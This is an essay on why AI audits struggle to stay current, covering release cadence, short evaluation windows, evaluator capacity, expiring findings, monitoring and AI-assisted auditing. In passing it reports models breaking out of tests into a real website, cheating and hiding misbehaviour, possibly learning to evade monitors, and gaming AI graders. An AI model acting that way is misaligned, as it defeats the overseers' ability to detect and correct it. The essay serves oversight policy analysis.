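High scores can also exaggerate what a model can do in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. METR's new results partly support this, since models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Real work may therefore be a better test than another set of puzzles, but outsiders would need the company's records to assess it.

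### What an annual audit would have missed

An auditor who finished examining Anthropic's models in November 2025, just after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and planned to return a year later would have missed at least nine new models by late September 2026.

| Anthropic model | When it appeared | Models missed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 |
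| Mythos Preview | By May 2026 | 2 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 6 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 9 |

The dates come from METR's log of its measurements, Anthropic's June system card, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of Opus 5, a July study by Kirgis and colleagues that used Opus 4.8, and reports by 9to5Mac and Reuters. The list leaves out Anthropic's smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, so the total may be higher. Illinois will require only one audit a year. A second audit at the end of May would still have missed at least five of the nine.

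Some findings would have remained useful, especially those about governance, which usually go out of date slowly. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, so an auditor's praise for that promise in November would have been out of date within three months.

A conclusion can also become doubtful while an auditor is checking it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

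Anthropic's own estimates had also risen. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the document published with Opus 5.5. The estimate in a later document, for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's corresponding estimate was 1.9 times because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

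METR's range is wide enough that Anthropic's August conclusion may still be right. If it is wrong, we can't tell whether it was already wrong in August or became wrong later. Readers can't settle the question from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The unreleased models matter for safety as well as for the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October and that staff were using its most capable internal model in their work. A model can try to escape during training, or tamper with research once staff start using it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed for OpenAI's internal agents. An audit that began only when a model went on sale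 would have come too late to examine these risks.

### How much of the time an audit is current

Suppose a company replaces its main model every d days, and an auditor starts work on the day of each release and takes t days. Customers then have a current audit for (d − t) / d of the time. The table compares two values of d, the 110 days between major releases that Gomez and colleagues give and half that, 55 days.

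| Length of the audit | New model every 110 days | New model every 55 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 87% | 75% |
| 30 days | 73% | 45% |
| 78 days, the length of METR's work at Anthropic | 29% | 0% |

If an audit starts at release and takes longer than the interval between releases, customers never have a current audit. An auditor who gets the model 30 days before release and takes 30 days can report on launch day, so the audit stays current until the next release.

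### How long evaluators get before a release

Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Outside evaluators rarely get that long. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before launch, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment.

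Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single time horizon. The roughly 1,000 test runs could finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious results. Ten days might therefore allow one measurement but leave no time to investigate anything surprising.

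There is less evidence that testing time is still shrinking. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight calendar days in April 2026 and to Astra for six later in the year. Both periods were short, but two tests by one evaluator are too few to show a trend.

OpenAI also revised its account of the tests after the launch. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and updated it six days later. Among other changes, it explained which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model reliable. An outside reviewer would have wanted this information before the model went on sale.

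Evaluators have had more time for work that isn't tied to a launch. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives Apollo four months. These projects can examine questions that no one could answer in four days, but a company may release several models before a project ends.

### Fewer than 50 people

CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of people. Most of those employees don't work on safety, so the number of safety testers at each company would be a better comparison. But METR warns that its limited capacity may force it to skip some models, and it lists Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon.

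Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That is more than a tenth of METR's staff. If METR placed six people at each of the four companies in its earlier study of internal AI agents, it would need about half of its staff.

Other evaluators are growing quickly. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks from particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). But new staff need time to learn how a frontier company works, and frontier companies are competing with evaluators for the same people.

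Evaluators also need safer places to run their tests as models improve. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), OpenAI describes how Irregular gave a fictional target in a test the same name as a real website and mistakenly connected the test to the internet. An OpenAI model then broke into the real site. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, models from OpenAI and another company acted outside the test's limits. Irregular paused its evaluations and the Institute stopped the related ones. Both were right to do so, but the companies could keep developing new models while the evaluators fixed their systems.

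### Insiders start sooner

A company's own staff don't have to wait for access. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's August finding about Astra's hacking abilities came from internal tests over the previous few days. The finding came almost four weeks before launch. OpenAI has also introduced an alignment test that can block a model's internal use. An outside auditor who gets access shortly before launch can't prevent harm during internal use.

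Internal auditors could check whether such a test is sound and whether anyone has bypassed it. But they usually have to work to the release schedule, which commercial pressure can shorten. Even if they get the model two months before an outsider does, they may have too little time to answer a difficult question.

An outside auditor may wait for access and then take months to publish. METR's study of AI agents at four companies covered February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May, when its description of the agents was about two months old. METR expected that within months agents would be much better able to keep operating without permission, and it tentatively planned another study for late 2026.

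A company can also slow down, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to test its safeguards. If every company gave outsiders 20 business days with a finished model before release, a 110-day cycle would lengthen by roughly 25%, to about 138 days. The delay would be shorter if outsiders worked alongside the company's own testers. Delaying a release by a few weeks is expensive, but it would do more to keep audits current than asking evaluators to work faster.

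### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when any of them stops holding. In the novice experiment, the auditor might write that the result applies only to the tested version of the model, with the same filters and no access to laboratory software. If the company gives the model access to that software in March, the finding expires in March, even if the next audit isn't due until November. An insurer could then stop giving a discount based on the old result.

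This prevents people from relying on an outdated finding, but it doesn't produce a new one. It also depends on someone noticing the change. The company usually knows first and may prefer to call it minor, so the auditor needs direct access to a record of changes.

Brundage and colleagues combine expiry conditions with three kinds of checks. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor things that can change at any time, such as a company's filter settings.

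Audit triggers have to come early enough, so for a frontier model, the end of training or the first internal use is a better trigger than public release. Triggers must also account for small changes that add up. If a company has to call the auditor only when an update raises a model's score by at least 10%, four updates of 8% each would raise the score by 36% without a review. The auditor can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it examined instead of the one just before it.

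Too many triggers would make full reviews too frequent. At Anthropic's recent pace, fully reviewing every new model would mean starting a review about once a month. A short test could show which models need a longer review, but it would have to be hard enough to tell the models apart.

### How much work monitoring leaves for people

Continuous monitoring is the fastest way to notice a problem, but it can overwhelm the people who investigate its alerts. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, and ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,009 alerts, nine of them real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 84 hours of work every day.

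A monitor may raise few alerts because it is missing misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had been able to detect GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour. If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR writes that a traditional evaluation before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

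An auditor with that access could stage harmless fake attacks and count how many the monitor catches. Without such tests, continuous monitoring is just part of the company's own risk management. Brundage and colleagues include continuous monitoring by auditors in the higher assurance levels, which weren't yet feasible when they wrote.

### Using AI to audit AI

AI could help small audit teams keep up. METR already uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and several people then check the flagged attempts. AI could also rerun old tests on every new version of a model, or compare thousands of configuration files with the ones an auditor approved. These tasks suit AI because a person can check the answers.

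AI is much less useful for deciding what to test. In METR's November study, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An automated auditor might therefore run last year's tests faster without detecting that they no longer measure the right thing.

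Relying on the auditee's own model adds further risks. The company controls which version the auditor gets, and the model may have the same weaknesses as the one being audited. If two AI reviewers each miss 20% of deceptive records, both will miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but could miss the full 20% if they have the same weaknesses. An auditor should therefore try to use a model from a different developer and have people read a random sample of the records, including ones that neither model flagged.

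A model may also learn to impress an AI auditor. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on OpenAI's late-November release, Zvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's judgement, but a model with that skill could score well on an automated audit without being safe.

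The auditee's model may still be the most capable one available. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's three internal models are better than any the public has seen. An auditor who refuses to use them may have to examine a stronger model with a weaker one, but using them means depending on the company for help in judging its own work. METR and Redwood Research depended on the auditee in this way when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the Hugging Face attack.
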